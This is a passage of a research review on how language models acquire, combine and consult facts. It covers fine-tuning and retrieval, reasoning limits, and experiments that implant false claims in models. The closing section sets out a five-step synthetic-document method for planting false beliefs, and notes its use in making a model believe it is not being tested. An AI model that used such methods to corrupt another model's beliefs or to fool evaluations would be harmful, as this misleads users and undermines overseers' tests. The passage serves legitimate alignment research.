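- **A structured world.** About 2,200 short encyclopedia-style documents described 110 categories of animals and objects. The relations came from the real world, but the words were invented, so dogs became "gruds" and mammals became "abmes". The tests covered rewordings, reversals, syllogisms, and categories about which the documents stated only one fact.

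On the celebrities, the model reversed almost every fact when the dataset was in the prompt and almost none after fine-tuning. The test offered four names, so guessing would have scored about 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it had learned which names tend to be answers, and always chose names that had come after a description somewhere in training, regardless of the question. This habit would have hidden any weaker link between the description and the right name.

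On the nonsense datasets, the model also did better with the text in its prompt than after fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin on some tests. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct syllogisms, perhaps because a few valid forms match simple word associations. A model trained on many examples of "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may produce "All X include Z" by association rather than deduction. The nonsense words also seem to have made the prompt harder to use. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model became much worse at reversing facts in the prompt. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller Gemini model did worse with the text in its prompt than after fine-tuning, so the prompt's advantage depends partly on how well a model can use a long prompt.

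Lampinen and colleagues also found an exception to the reversal curse. In the structured world, the model got reversals right more often than chance after fine-tuning alone. They suggest that other facts provided a second route to the answer. If the documents state that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the model can get from eagles to birds by way of wings. A model might similarly connect the Corran lighthouse to Lindqvist if the documents mentioned its slate staircase and described slate staircases as her trademark.

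That route relies on association rather than logic, and could lead the model to credit Lindqvist with another architect's slate staircase. Even so, it suggests that experiments with isolated sentences underestimate what models learn from ordinary testimony, because real documents about a building usually describe it from several directions and mention many of the same people and places.

### Adding the conclusions to the training text

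If a model can draw conclusions from a text in its prompt, it can write them down and a developer can add them to the training set. Lampinen and colleagues tried this by prompting a model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences, and by giving it the whole dataset and asking what followed from each document in combination with the others. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these additions improved results on all the main datasets, and often worked better than putting the original text in the prompt. It even helped with simple rewordings. The categories with only one stated fact remained difficult.

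The additions worked better when the researchers split the documents into separate sentences. When a sentence directly follows a paraphrase of itself, the model can already predict most of it, so the loss is low, training changes the weights little, and the model learns less than it would from the sentence alone.

A more mechanical remedy doesn't require a model to write any text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

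#### Expanding a small library

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, applied a similar idea to real writing. They started with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 listed the important people, places and ideas in each text, then wrote about how pairs and triples of them were related. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original amount.

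The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, on the new text and gave it 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions about the originals. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, compared with 51.3% for GPT-4 answering without the texts. Training on the originals alone slightly lowered Llama's accuracy. Training on repeated paraphrases helped much less than training on text about relations, which suggests that the model needed to see the facts connected in new ways, not just reworded.

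Yang and colleagues describe this as rearranging knowledge rather than creating it, and they give a simple mathematical model of the process. Imagine a table with a row and a column for every person, place or idea. A cell contains 1 if the trained model knows how the two are related and 0 if it doesn't. Training on the original texts fills in only the pairs that the texts relate directly. In each round, the writing model picks a pair at random. If a chain of stated relations connects them, it writes out the connection, and training fills in the corresponding cells. After t rounds, the share of filled cells is roughly

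p + C · (1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of pairs that the originals relate directly, and C depends on how many pairs a chain can connect. The other terms describe how quickly the cells fill. In each round, a fraction μ(k) of the pairs has a chance aₖ of being filled. The total can never exceed what follows from the originals, which philosophers call their deductive closure. The formula fits the measured accuracy well, but it is flexible enough that a good fit is only modest evidence for the explanation.

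This mathematical model assumes that the trained model makes no inferences of its own, which is probably too pessimistic. In one example, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions compared a journalist's remarks on American dentistry with his remarks on the film *Fight Club*. The remarks came from separate articles, and no generated document discussed more than one article.

#### Whether this counts as inference

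These methods mostly rely on another model, or the same model at another time, to do the reasoning. If someone adds "The designer of the Corran lighthouse was Ada Lindqvist" to the training set, a model that then names her is recalling that sentence and need not have inferred anything from the original statement.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found evidence of this inside models. They studied training methods that hide some words and make the model fill them in from the words on both sides. Models trained with two such methods reversed 86% and 45% of the held-out celebrity facts, while models trained the ordinary way reversed almost none. But both figures fell to zero when training never hid the celebrity's name, so the models needed practice at predicting the name from the description.

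The researchers then compared the models' activations for a fact and for its reversal. The two were far apart, and a linear probe could not reliably tell a true reversal pair from some other pairs of facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions separately, although their probe could have missed a more complicated connection. If they are right, a developer who corrected "Lindqvist designed the lighthouse" might leave the model's old answer to "Who designed the lighthouse?" in place, whereas a person who understood the correction would change that answer too.

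But people also remember conclusions that they worked out earlier. A student who reads a chapter, writes out what follows from it and revises from those notes has still learned from the chapter. Lampinen and colleagues make a similar comparison with what the psychologist Tania Lombrozo calls "learning by thinking", in which a person or machine makes information easier to use without receiving more of it. The comparison with the student fits best when a model writes its own notes, and less well for Llama 3 8B, which learned from notes written by GPT-4.

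### Working out the answer in writing

Adding conclusions to the training set helps only with the conclusions someone thought to add. A model can instead recall the relevant facts when it receives a question, write them down and reason from them. Each fact it writes becomes part of the text it is working from, as if a user had put it in the prompt.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts, teaching the two facts in each pair separately. All four models recalled the individual facts perfectly. They also combined the facts well when they wrote out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

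Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to get better at this kind of reasoning. They first fine-tuned it on 7,140 documents about an invented world like the one in the 2025 study. A separate teacher model then wrote a few examples of useful reasoning, such as recalling related facts and checking a possible answer against them. Next, the researchers used reinforcement learning with 974 questions, rewarding Gemini for correct answers. They also trained it on another 7,140 documents about a second invented world, but gave it no reasoning practice on that world.

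To answer a question, the model had to list every correct item, such as all the properties of an animal. On syllogisms, the trained model did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. The trained model also did about as well on the second world as on the first, so it had learned how to use facts in its weights and not just the answers to one set of questions. Adding written conclusions about the first world to the training set did not improve performance on the second.

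#### Reversals with and without another route

Chaudhry and colleagues separated reversals that the model could work out from other facts from strict reversals, which it could work out only by reversing a statement. Reasoning helped a lot with the first kind but only somewhat with strict reversals, on which the model still did much worse than when it had the text in its prompt.

They found the same on a version of the celebrity test. This time they also trained the model to produce every celebrity's name without a description, so that it would not avoid names it had never had to predict. The ordinary fine-tuned model still failed, even with 16 attempts at each question. The reasoning model sometimes succeeded by guessing and checking. When asked who had swum with the mythical Kraken, it recalled one celebrity after another, some of them twice, and rejected each whose description didn't match,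 including an architect, a hoverboard racer and a novelist.

With this method, the model goes from each name to a description, which is the direction it learned, and stops when the description fits, so it never has to reverse anything. But it must come up with the right name, and the model also made mistakes when checking. The dataset had only 120 names, while a model trying to find the designer of the Corran lighthouse this way might have to go through thousands of architects, unless something else about the building narrowed the search.

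### Why a memorized fact can be out of reach

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a vector for every token and passes it to the next. To answer "What stone did Lindqvist use for the building she designed?" without writing out intermediate steps, the model has to identify the building as the lighthouse in some layers, then retrieve the lighthouse's stone, granite, in later ones. A model that has learned both facts can still fail if the information about the lighthouse isn't where the later layers can use it.

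In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by fine-tuning six models with 1 to 8 billion weights on real facts from a biomedical database, very few of which the models already knew. For example, they trained the models to answer two separate questions, which gene is expressed in the embryo and which drug targets that gene, and then asked which drug targets genes expressed in the embryo. The models recalled about 99% of the individual facts but correctly answered only 8% to 18% of the combined questions.

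They did much better, scoring 77% to 87%, when asked what two things had in common, such as which protein carries two particular drugs. That task required less inference, because the model had often already memorized the right answer for each drug separately.

The researchers then used a method they call self-patching. They ran a question through the model and saved the vectors at one layer for the first thing named in the question, such as "embryo". They then ran the question again and put those vectors into a different layer. This adds no new information, so if the answer becomes correct, the model already contained the necessary information but had not used it at the right layer. The table gives the results for three Qwen models from Alibaba.

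| How the model answered combined questions | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 7.8% | 11.4% | 12.4% |
| After written reasoning | 13.2% | 28.8% | 39.0% |
| With vectors from an unrelated question | 15.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% |
| With its own vectors moved | 44.0% | 54.2% | 50.4% |

Moving vectors into the middle layers worked best. The useful vectors came from both late and early layers, so the problem is not simply that the model retrieves the first fact too late. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores facts where the model can recall them directly, but often not where its middle layers can use them for further reasoning. Training then does little to fix this, because the loss is close to zero once the model can recall the individual facts.

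The last row of the table overstates how much of this knowledge is accessible. The researchers counted a question as solved if moving the vectors between any pair of layers produced the right answer. The model with 3 billion weights has 36 layers, which gives 1,296 combinations. The test with unrelated vectors allowed far fewer attempts, so some of the difference between the last two rows could be luck. Luck probably doesn't explain all of it, because the successful moves were concentrated in particular layers.

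A proposed repair gives a more realistic estimate. During fine-tuning, Dai and colleagues added a penalty to the loss when the vector for a name in a middle layer differed from the vector for the same name in a later layer:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · ‖h_middle − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

Here h is the vector at each layer, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The researchers used one fixed pair of layers for each model and did not move any vectors during testing. Accuracy on combined questions rose from 9.6% to 18.7% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and by about a fifth for two small Llama models. Recall of individual facts hardly changed. The result supports their explanation, but the models still got more than four in five combined questions wrong.

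#### Facts that a model has never used in a combination

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a related explanation. The researchers trained a small network from scratch on invented facts and on examples that combined some of them. The network could then make new combinations, but only if the second fact had already been the second step in some training example. It failed when the second fact had appeared in training only on its own.

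In their account, the network's lower layers look up a single fact and its upper layers only turn the result into an output, so the upper layers are not trained to look up that fact from an intermediate result. When the researchers made the network run the same layers twice, so that the second pass could look up facts the same way as the first, it succeeded on combinations it had previously gotten wrong.

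Running the layers twice isn't always enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), an ordinary looped network answered almost none of the questions that required combining facts it had seen only separately. The researchers had given it fewer examples of combining facts, which may explain the difference. They then designed a network that feeds the intermediate answer into the second pass in the same form as an ordinary word. When they trained it to predict every token, as language models do, its accuracy on these questions reached 78% on average and then declined, even though it could still recall both facts.

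Training larger models on more text helps, but slowly. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, Allen-Zhu (2026) found that pretrained models began to combine two facts without writing out any reasoning only in the largest runs, which used 8 billion weights and a trillion training tokens. Even then, adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the advantage over guessing. Allen-Zhu suggests that larger models may do better, and the leading models of late 2026 are much larger than those tested.

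### Whether failing to infer means not knowing

People don't believe everything that follows from what they know, so a model that fails on a long chain of inferences may still know each step. People often miss even a two-step inference because they don't think of both facts at the same time.

A failed reversal is harder to excuse, since it takes almost no thought to get from "Lindqvist designed the lighthouse" to "the lighthouse's designer was Lindqvist." People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as extreme as the one they found. If a person read that Lindqvist designed the lighthouse and then thought him no more likely to be its designer than a random stranger, they would seem not to have understood what they read.

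The fine-tuned models could do more than recite memorized text, since they answered new wordings as long as the name and description came in the familiar order. They resemble someone who can't think of an actor's name but recognises it immediately when a friend suggests it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, could often confirm the right celebrity when it reasoned by guess and check, once it had thought of the name. In those cases it had the information but couldn't find it from the description.

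How much this matters also depends on whether the model may write before it answers. A person who has to work out the implications of a fact on paper still counts as knowing the fact. Current models usually reason in writing too, so their immediate answers are a poor measure of what they can do with a fact. By the standard of usable knowledge, a model that combines two learned facts in writing passes the test of inference for those facts. Strict reversals remain the clearest failure. A model fine-tuned on the sentence about Lindqvist might confirm that she designed the Corran lighthouse if a user suggested her name, but name another architect if the user asked who designed it.

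## Experiments comparing fine-tuning with giving the model a text to consult

A developer who wants a model to answer questions about the Corran lighthouse can let it look things up in the harbour archive instead of training it on the archive. Models usually reason better from a text in the prompt than from the same text in training. But something has to find the right text first, and it isn't obvious that a model knows what the archive contains just because it can search there.

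### How a model consults a library

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, describe the standard form of retrieval augmentation, which has four steps:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the library into passages. A separate network, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, and passages on similar subjects get similar vectors.
2. When a user asks who designed the Corran lighthouse, the embedding model turns the question into a vector too. The program compares it with the passages' vectors and selects the K passages with the highest dot products.
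3. The program pastes those passages into the prompt ahead of the question.
4. The language model answers, with its weights unchanged.

In symbols, the model M answers a question q with M(b₁ ‖ … ‖ b_K ‖ q) instead of M(q), where b₁ to b_K are the passages and ‖ joins texts end to end. Ovadia and colleagues tried values of K up to five, and the best value varied from test to test with no clear pattern.

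The search can fail before the model does anything. If the tower appears in the archive only as "Miss Lindqvist's tower at the harbour mouth" and the question uses a different name, the passage with the answer may score too low for the program to select it.

### Which method answers more questions

Later studies often start from Ovadia and colleagues' 2023 comparison of the two methods. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 910 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles about events in the United States that were too recent to appear in the pretraining data of the three small models they tested. They then gave the models the articles through retrieval, fine-tuning, or both.

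| Model | No articles | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with ten paraphrases | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval did much better than fine-tuning, and Llama 2 scored below chance after fine-tuning on the plain articles. But the test favored retrieval because GPT-4 had written each question from a single passage in the library, so one successful search put the answer in the prompt. The training was also limited by later standards, and accuracy was still rising with each extra paraphrase.

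Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, using over 10,000 questions about events of 2024 that were meant to require several facts at once. Their three models, each with about 7 billion weights, scored 32% to 39% after fine-tuning on the raw articles and 65% to 75% with retrieval. Fine-tuning on questions and answers did better than either, at 81% to 88%.

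That last result is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. Different models wrote the training and test questions, but both worked from the same short passages, so many of the tested facts had probably appeared in training as answers. The fine-tuned models also practised choosing among four options, and may have learned what a correct option tends to look like. Yang and colleagues note that this kind of training can mix learning facts with learning the task.

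Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems in *Synthetic Mixed Training* by testing on existing benchmarks. They had other models write documents about each source text, along with open-ended questions and explained answers, and trained two models with 8 billion weights on an equal mix of documents and question-answer pairs. For comparison, they gave the same models without this training eight retrieved passages per question.

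| Source texts | Model | Retrieval only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stories | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| Long stories | Qwen3 8B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| Medical documents | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| Medical documents | Qwen3 8B | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| Financial documents | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Financial documents | Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

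Training beat retrieval in five of the six comparisons, but some of the margins are slight. The medical test has 400 questions, so Llama's lead there is about five questions. A safer conclusion is that a well-trained small model can match retrieval on a fixed collection of texts. But Han and colleagues estimate that to do so, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights needed about 100 times as much generated text as the original stories contained, and one with 1.7 billion weights needed about 800 times as much.

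The model learned how to recall information, among other things, from the generated questions. Training on questions about the medical documents made it better at learning from documents about the stories, although the two sets of documents have no facts in common.

Combining fine-tuning with retrieval gave the best score every time, whereas in 2023 fine-tuning had made retrieval work worse. Better training probably explains the change, since the 2023 models had gained too little from fine-tuning to make up for any damage it did. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which compared passages in the prompt with passages converted into weights, also supports combining the two.

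In the study, a Llama model with 1 billion weights averaged 28.0% with the passages in the prompt, 25.6% with the passages in the weights, and 30.6% with both.

Retrieval also helps with texts that a model has already trained on. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 3 billion weights from scratch, then gave the larger ones a library of either new text or text from their own training data. The training text gave 72% to 92% of the improvement that the new text gave. Most of the benefit therefore came from making information easier to reach, which fits the evidence that models often can't use facts they have memorized.

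### When the text contradicts the weights

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested how 31 models with up to 32 billion weights respond when a prompt contradicts what they have memorized. Each prompt stated a false fact, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked about it. Larger models tended to give the memorized answer more often. Every model became more likely to give the false answer when a fluent passage elaborating the falsehood replaced the bare statement. The wording of the question could have a larger effect than model size or the added elaboration. In one Qwen3 model, changing a plain question to a sentence beginning "Of course" shifted the rate of memorized answers by 95 percentage points.

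Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five larger models with 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. For each question, a one-sentence document gave a wrong answer. Sometimes the model saw the document before answering, and sometimes it saw the document after answering, with a message stating that a new source contradicted its answer. In a smaller test of 100 questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer.

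| Model | Document first, well-known facts | Model answers first, obscure facts | Model answers first, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

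In the first column, the models may have answered from the document without believing it, since a statement followed by a question looks like a reading exercise. A person might also answer it from the page. The last column supports this interpretation for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. They saw the same sort of false sentence but mostly ignored it when told to, so their weights still held the original answer.

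The models dropped answers they had just given, which is harder to excuse. One unsupported sentence from an unnamed source is an unfounded challenge, yet Claude and GPT-5.5 changed their answers in response about 70% of the time, even on well-known facts. That fails the standard of usable knowledge, at least where the first answer was right. But the first answer was often wrong. Without any document, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so on obscure facts many of them were replacing one wrong answer with another.

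What a model learned in training can still affect its answers when it is told to rely on a document. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models told to use only a passage did worse on knowledge-heavy tasks when the passage contradicted what they had learned.

### How evidence changes a model's confidence

A model could repeat a doubtful text while becoming less sure of its answer, as a careful person would. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested for this in *From Evidence to Belief*, using a standard from Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of degree. Evidence E supports a claim H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), counts against it if P(H | E) is smaller, and is irrelevant if the two are equal.

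The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with several kinds of evidence and asked how confident they were in their answers. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions:

| Evidence in the prompt | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Correct explanation | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half of the explanation | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Explanation plus sentences contradicting it | 97.7% | 90.5% |
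| Right answer reached by guesswork or vague memory | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| Explanation of something else | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| False explanation | 87.5% | 67.5% |

Good evidence raised confidence and false evidence lowered it, as the standard requires. Irrelevant evidence lowered confidence more than false evidence did, though it should have made no difference. The guesswork result is the most interesting for testimony. GPT-4o became slightly less confident when its source admitted to guessing, but it still used the guess, and its accuracy rose by 15 points.

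Kim and colleagues also count the models' response to contradictory evidence as a failure, because confidence rose when the prompt contradicted itself. That seems harsh, since the prompt contained the whole correct explanation and contradicted only about half of it. The measure is also a problem, because the models reported confidence in whatever answer they gave. If a false explanation changed the answer, the two figures measure confidence in different claims. A model fully persuaded by the false text could report high confidence, and the test would not show that its confidence in the truth had collapsed. Both models are now old.

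### Consulting a witness and remembering what one was told

A model that retrieves a text can cite the passage it used. The user can then read that passage, and whoever maintains the collection can replace it if it is wrong. A fine-tuned model may reproduce what a text said, but it generally can't identify the text as its source.

Forgetting a source doesn't ordinarily destroy knowledge. A woman who read years ago that Lindqvist designed the lighthouse may still know this, even if she can no longer name the newspaper. But suppose she learns that the *Corran Gazette* used to invent its stories. She can't tell whether this affects her belief, because she doesn't know whether she read it in the *Gazette*. Having forgotten the source, she can't use any defeaters that concern it. The owner of a retrieval system, by contrast, can remove the *Gazette* from the library so that later searches won't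 use it.

This contrast is a little too simple, because a citation doesn't prove that the model used the text it cites. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) makes this objection to retrieval. A model could answer "Lindqvist" from its weights and then cite a passage that agrees. The user could still check whether the passage supports the answer, but removing the passage might not change what the model answers.

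Training can also preserve, to some extent, the link between facts and their sources. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which models without retrieval invented as many as 86% to 91% of their references. Huang and colleagues trained two small Qwen models to cite more accurately. They first put each document's title at the end of its text, which taught the models to cite passages they had memorized word for word but not facts worded differently. They then added generated questions that went from a title to its facts, and answers that went from facts to their titles, which raised the share of correct citations by up to 30 percentage points. The software allowed only titles that existed in the collection, so the models could cite the wrong document but not an invented one.

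A model trained this way is like someone who remembers that they probably read a fact in the *Gazette*. This is useful, but it shows only that the model has linked the fact to a title, not that it believes the fact because of the document. Sources also seem to help with recall. Han and colleagues found in early tests that leaving out details such as a story's title and author made their trained models less accurate.

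### Whether the library is part of the knower

If a model can name Lindqvist as the lighthouse's designer only when it searches the archive, it is unclear what has that knowledge. One could say that the model and the archive know it together. Reynolds similarly credits error correction to an "arrangement" of a model with its records and tools, and compares this to the extended-mind thesis that Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people.

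On the opposing view, looking something up is a way of coming to know it, so the model knows nothing about the lighthouse until it is given the passage, and it no longer knows anything about it after the conversation ends. Similarly, someone who owns an encyclopedia doesn't know everything in it. Reynolds doesn't settle the matter, and adds that an arrangement need not be a thinking subject.

Otto differs from the owner of an encyclopedia because his notebook is always with him, he can consult it easily, and he trusts it automatically. Retrieval systems meet the trust condition almost too well, since models readily repeat what a false document says. Whether they meet the other two conditions depends on how well the search works. Otto finds the address whenever he needs it, but a retrieval system that often misses the right passage is a poor substitute for memory.

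It makes sense to credit usable knowledge to whatever passes the tests. If a model passes only when it can consult the archive, then the model and archive together have usable knowledge, but the model alone does not. A fine-tuned model that passes without the archive has that knowledge on its own. This doesn't settle whether either system is a knower in the philosopher's sense. Counting the model and archive together as a knower raises a further difficulty, because an archive shared by many models would have to be part of many knowers at once.

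### What a library can't supply

A library has clear advantages for facts that change and for claims that someone may need to check or correct. But a search has to start from a question. Lindqvist designed the Corran lighthouse. Suppose an engineer asks a model why its walls are damp. The archive holds a letter about a customs house which mentions that Lindqvist's mortar always failed in salt air, but the letter doesn't mention Corran, so a search for damp lighthouse walls could easily miss it. A model that had learned about the mortar in training might bring it up without being asked about the architect. A model with a search tool could find the letter by looking up the architect and then searching for Lindqvist, but only if something it already knew prompted the first search.

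It is uncertain how often models make such connections. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that a network applies what it learned in training only when the task cues it, directly or by association. They contrast this with experiments in which rats explored a maze when neither hungry nor thirsty and later, when hungry, went straight to the food. They found that retrieval helped networks use such incidental information. But their "oracle" search was guaranteed to supply relevant material, so the experiments don't show how a system would recognize that the material was relevant.

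There is better evidence that training helps when the lesson is spread over many texts and no single passage states it. In *How To Train Your World Model*, Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had models predict what would happen next in five simulated settings, including an online shop and a negotiation, so that an agent could plan its actions. They compared fine-tuning each model on records of earlier attempts with retrieving the five most similar records for it to consult. Agents earned more with the fine-tuned model in 15 of 20 combinations of model and setting. In the online shop, an agent using Llama 3 8B earned 49% of what it could have earned with perfect predictions, compared with 24% using retrieval. Retrieval did better with all four models in a word game that involves hiding a secret, and it needed fewer records to be useful.

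Poor searching explains part of the difference, since the researchers estimate that the search found the relevant records less than 70% of the time. *CRMA* (2026) similarly reports that, in a small pilot on people's personal notes, retrieval was better at looking things up and fine-tuning was better at drawing inferences across the notes. The fine-tuned model had only 1.1 billion weights, while the retrieval system used the much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash.

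Ashok and colleagues also built a system that learned how each setting generally works by fine-tuning and retrieved particular records as needed. It did better than every other method in 17 of the 20 combinations.

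## Experiments that implant a claim and test how deeply it is held

A model that can recall a fact and reason from it may still drop the fact as soon as someone objects. Researchers have mostly tested how firmly models hold what they learned in fine-tuning by teaching them false claims. It's hard to tell what one more document saying that cakes bake at 350°F has added when a model already gives that answer. But if the model starts to answer 450°F after training on documents that give that figure, the documents are almost certainly the reason.

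Invented people and places offer a similar advantage, but they give the model nothing to unlearn. A false claim about cakes has to displace what the model learned from many recipes, so it is a harder test of what training can do. False beliefs also have practical uses. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) gives the example of making a model believe that nobody is testing it, to see whether it still behaves well. This works only if the model believes the claim and isn't just pretending to.

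### Writing a world in which the claim is true

Wang, Griffin and colleagues described synthetic document fine-tuning on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in April 2025. Slocum and colleagues built on it that October to measure what they call belief depth, which is how far an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary pretraining. They judge this by the claim's reach into related subjects, its robustness under pressure and its internal representation. Their version of the method has five steps:

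1. The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It includes supporting evidence and consequences. For the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for instance, it can settle whether a year is still the same length.
2. A language model lists kinds of documents that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, then thinks of specific documents of each kind and writes them.
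3. A model criticises and revises each document.
4. The researchers put the same short marker at the start of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. They fine-tune the target model on all of this with the usual next-token loss, leaving out the loss on the marker.

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and 40,000 web pages. They trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

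The marker and the web pages are meant to keep the model from bringing up the implanted subject everywhere, as a model trained on only one subject tends to do. For example, a model that had learned a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked for advice on choosing a career in health policy. With the marker, the model can learn to produce text about the subject only after the marker.

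The main experiments implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The claims fell into four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What the model had learned against it |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing |
| Earlier event | In 2022, the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf | Reports of the event |
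| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The first grade is of limited use because the original model often agreed with the false claims before any training. Slocum and colleagues used false claims that denied surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the false version was the more likely guess.

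### Prompting and direct weight editing

Slocum and colleagues compared the method with two that take less computation. One was prompting, for which they had Claude write 20 persuasive sets of standing instructions for each claim and kept the set that worked best.

Direct weight editing does without documents. Like Kaplan and colleagues' explanation of forgetting, it treats part of the network as a memory that links keys to values. Suppose W is the matrix that does the linking. The editor looks for a change Δ such that

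(W + Δ) · k_new = v_new, while Δ · k_old = 0

Here k_new is the key for "the optimal temperature for cake baking", v_new is the value that produces "450°F", and k_old stands for the keys of facts that should not change. AlphaEdit, the method Slocum and colleagues tested, is built around the second condition.

Editing did poorly on almost everything. It often changed one part or consequence of a claim without making the rest consistent with it, and making more edits per claim didn't reliably help. The difficulty seems to be that a story is hard to reduce to single links. The edit "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't specify which amendment. If the editor specifies the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment, the key also includes the extra words, and the new value becomes attached to that whole phrase instead of to the amendment.

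### Using the claim in other tasks

To test how far the false claim reached, Slocum and colleagues gave the models three kinds of task. In agentic tasks, a model used tools to do a job, such as writing code for a smart oven. Questions about causal implications covered topics such as safety rules in commercial bakeries, without mentioning the baking temperature. In Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a few assumptions, a model might estimate a bakery's oven maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Claude judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one.

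Models fine-tuned on documents used the implanted claims in all three, though less often on agentic tasks when the claim was egregious. One model was trained on the claim that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to repair a trading program, it built the idea into its code and cited an invented economist from the training documents. Another model's belief about gravity affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The training documents were all in English, but the models gave the implanted answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, which would be very hard to explain if they had only memorized sentences.

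The scores may be a little too high, because the judge skipped answers that didn't clearly fit either version. Prompted models also did well on these tests, so using a claim in many settings doesn't show that a model holds it firmly.

Other researchers have had less success with reach. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026), Højmark and Scheurer of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, worked mainly with two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They report that their models often recalled an implanted claim when asked about it directly but did not use it in tasks that called for it. The models did better when the researchers left out the marker or made the documents more specific to the test. For example, documents saying that European regulators like defensive programming did not reliably affect how a model rewrote a program, but documents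 saying what those regulators require when someone rewrites a program in TypeScript could work better. Success with more specific documents is weaker evidence of reach, however, because the model has less to infer.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found a similar limit with opinions. Training models on liberal or conservative conversations shifted their answers less on questions further from the subjects of those conversations.

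### Holding the claim under pressure

Slocum and colleagues found that fine-tuned models held to an implanted claim more firmly than prompted models when challenged. After a warning about fine-tuning on false information, the prompted models mostly went back to the truth, while the fine-tuned ones changed their answers only slightly. Fine-tuned models also usually missed the error in a passage that assumed the claim, unless the claim was one of the least plausible. In debates with Claude, prompted models often gave in, but fine-tuned models often argued back, citing details from the invented world.

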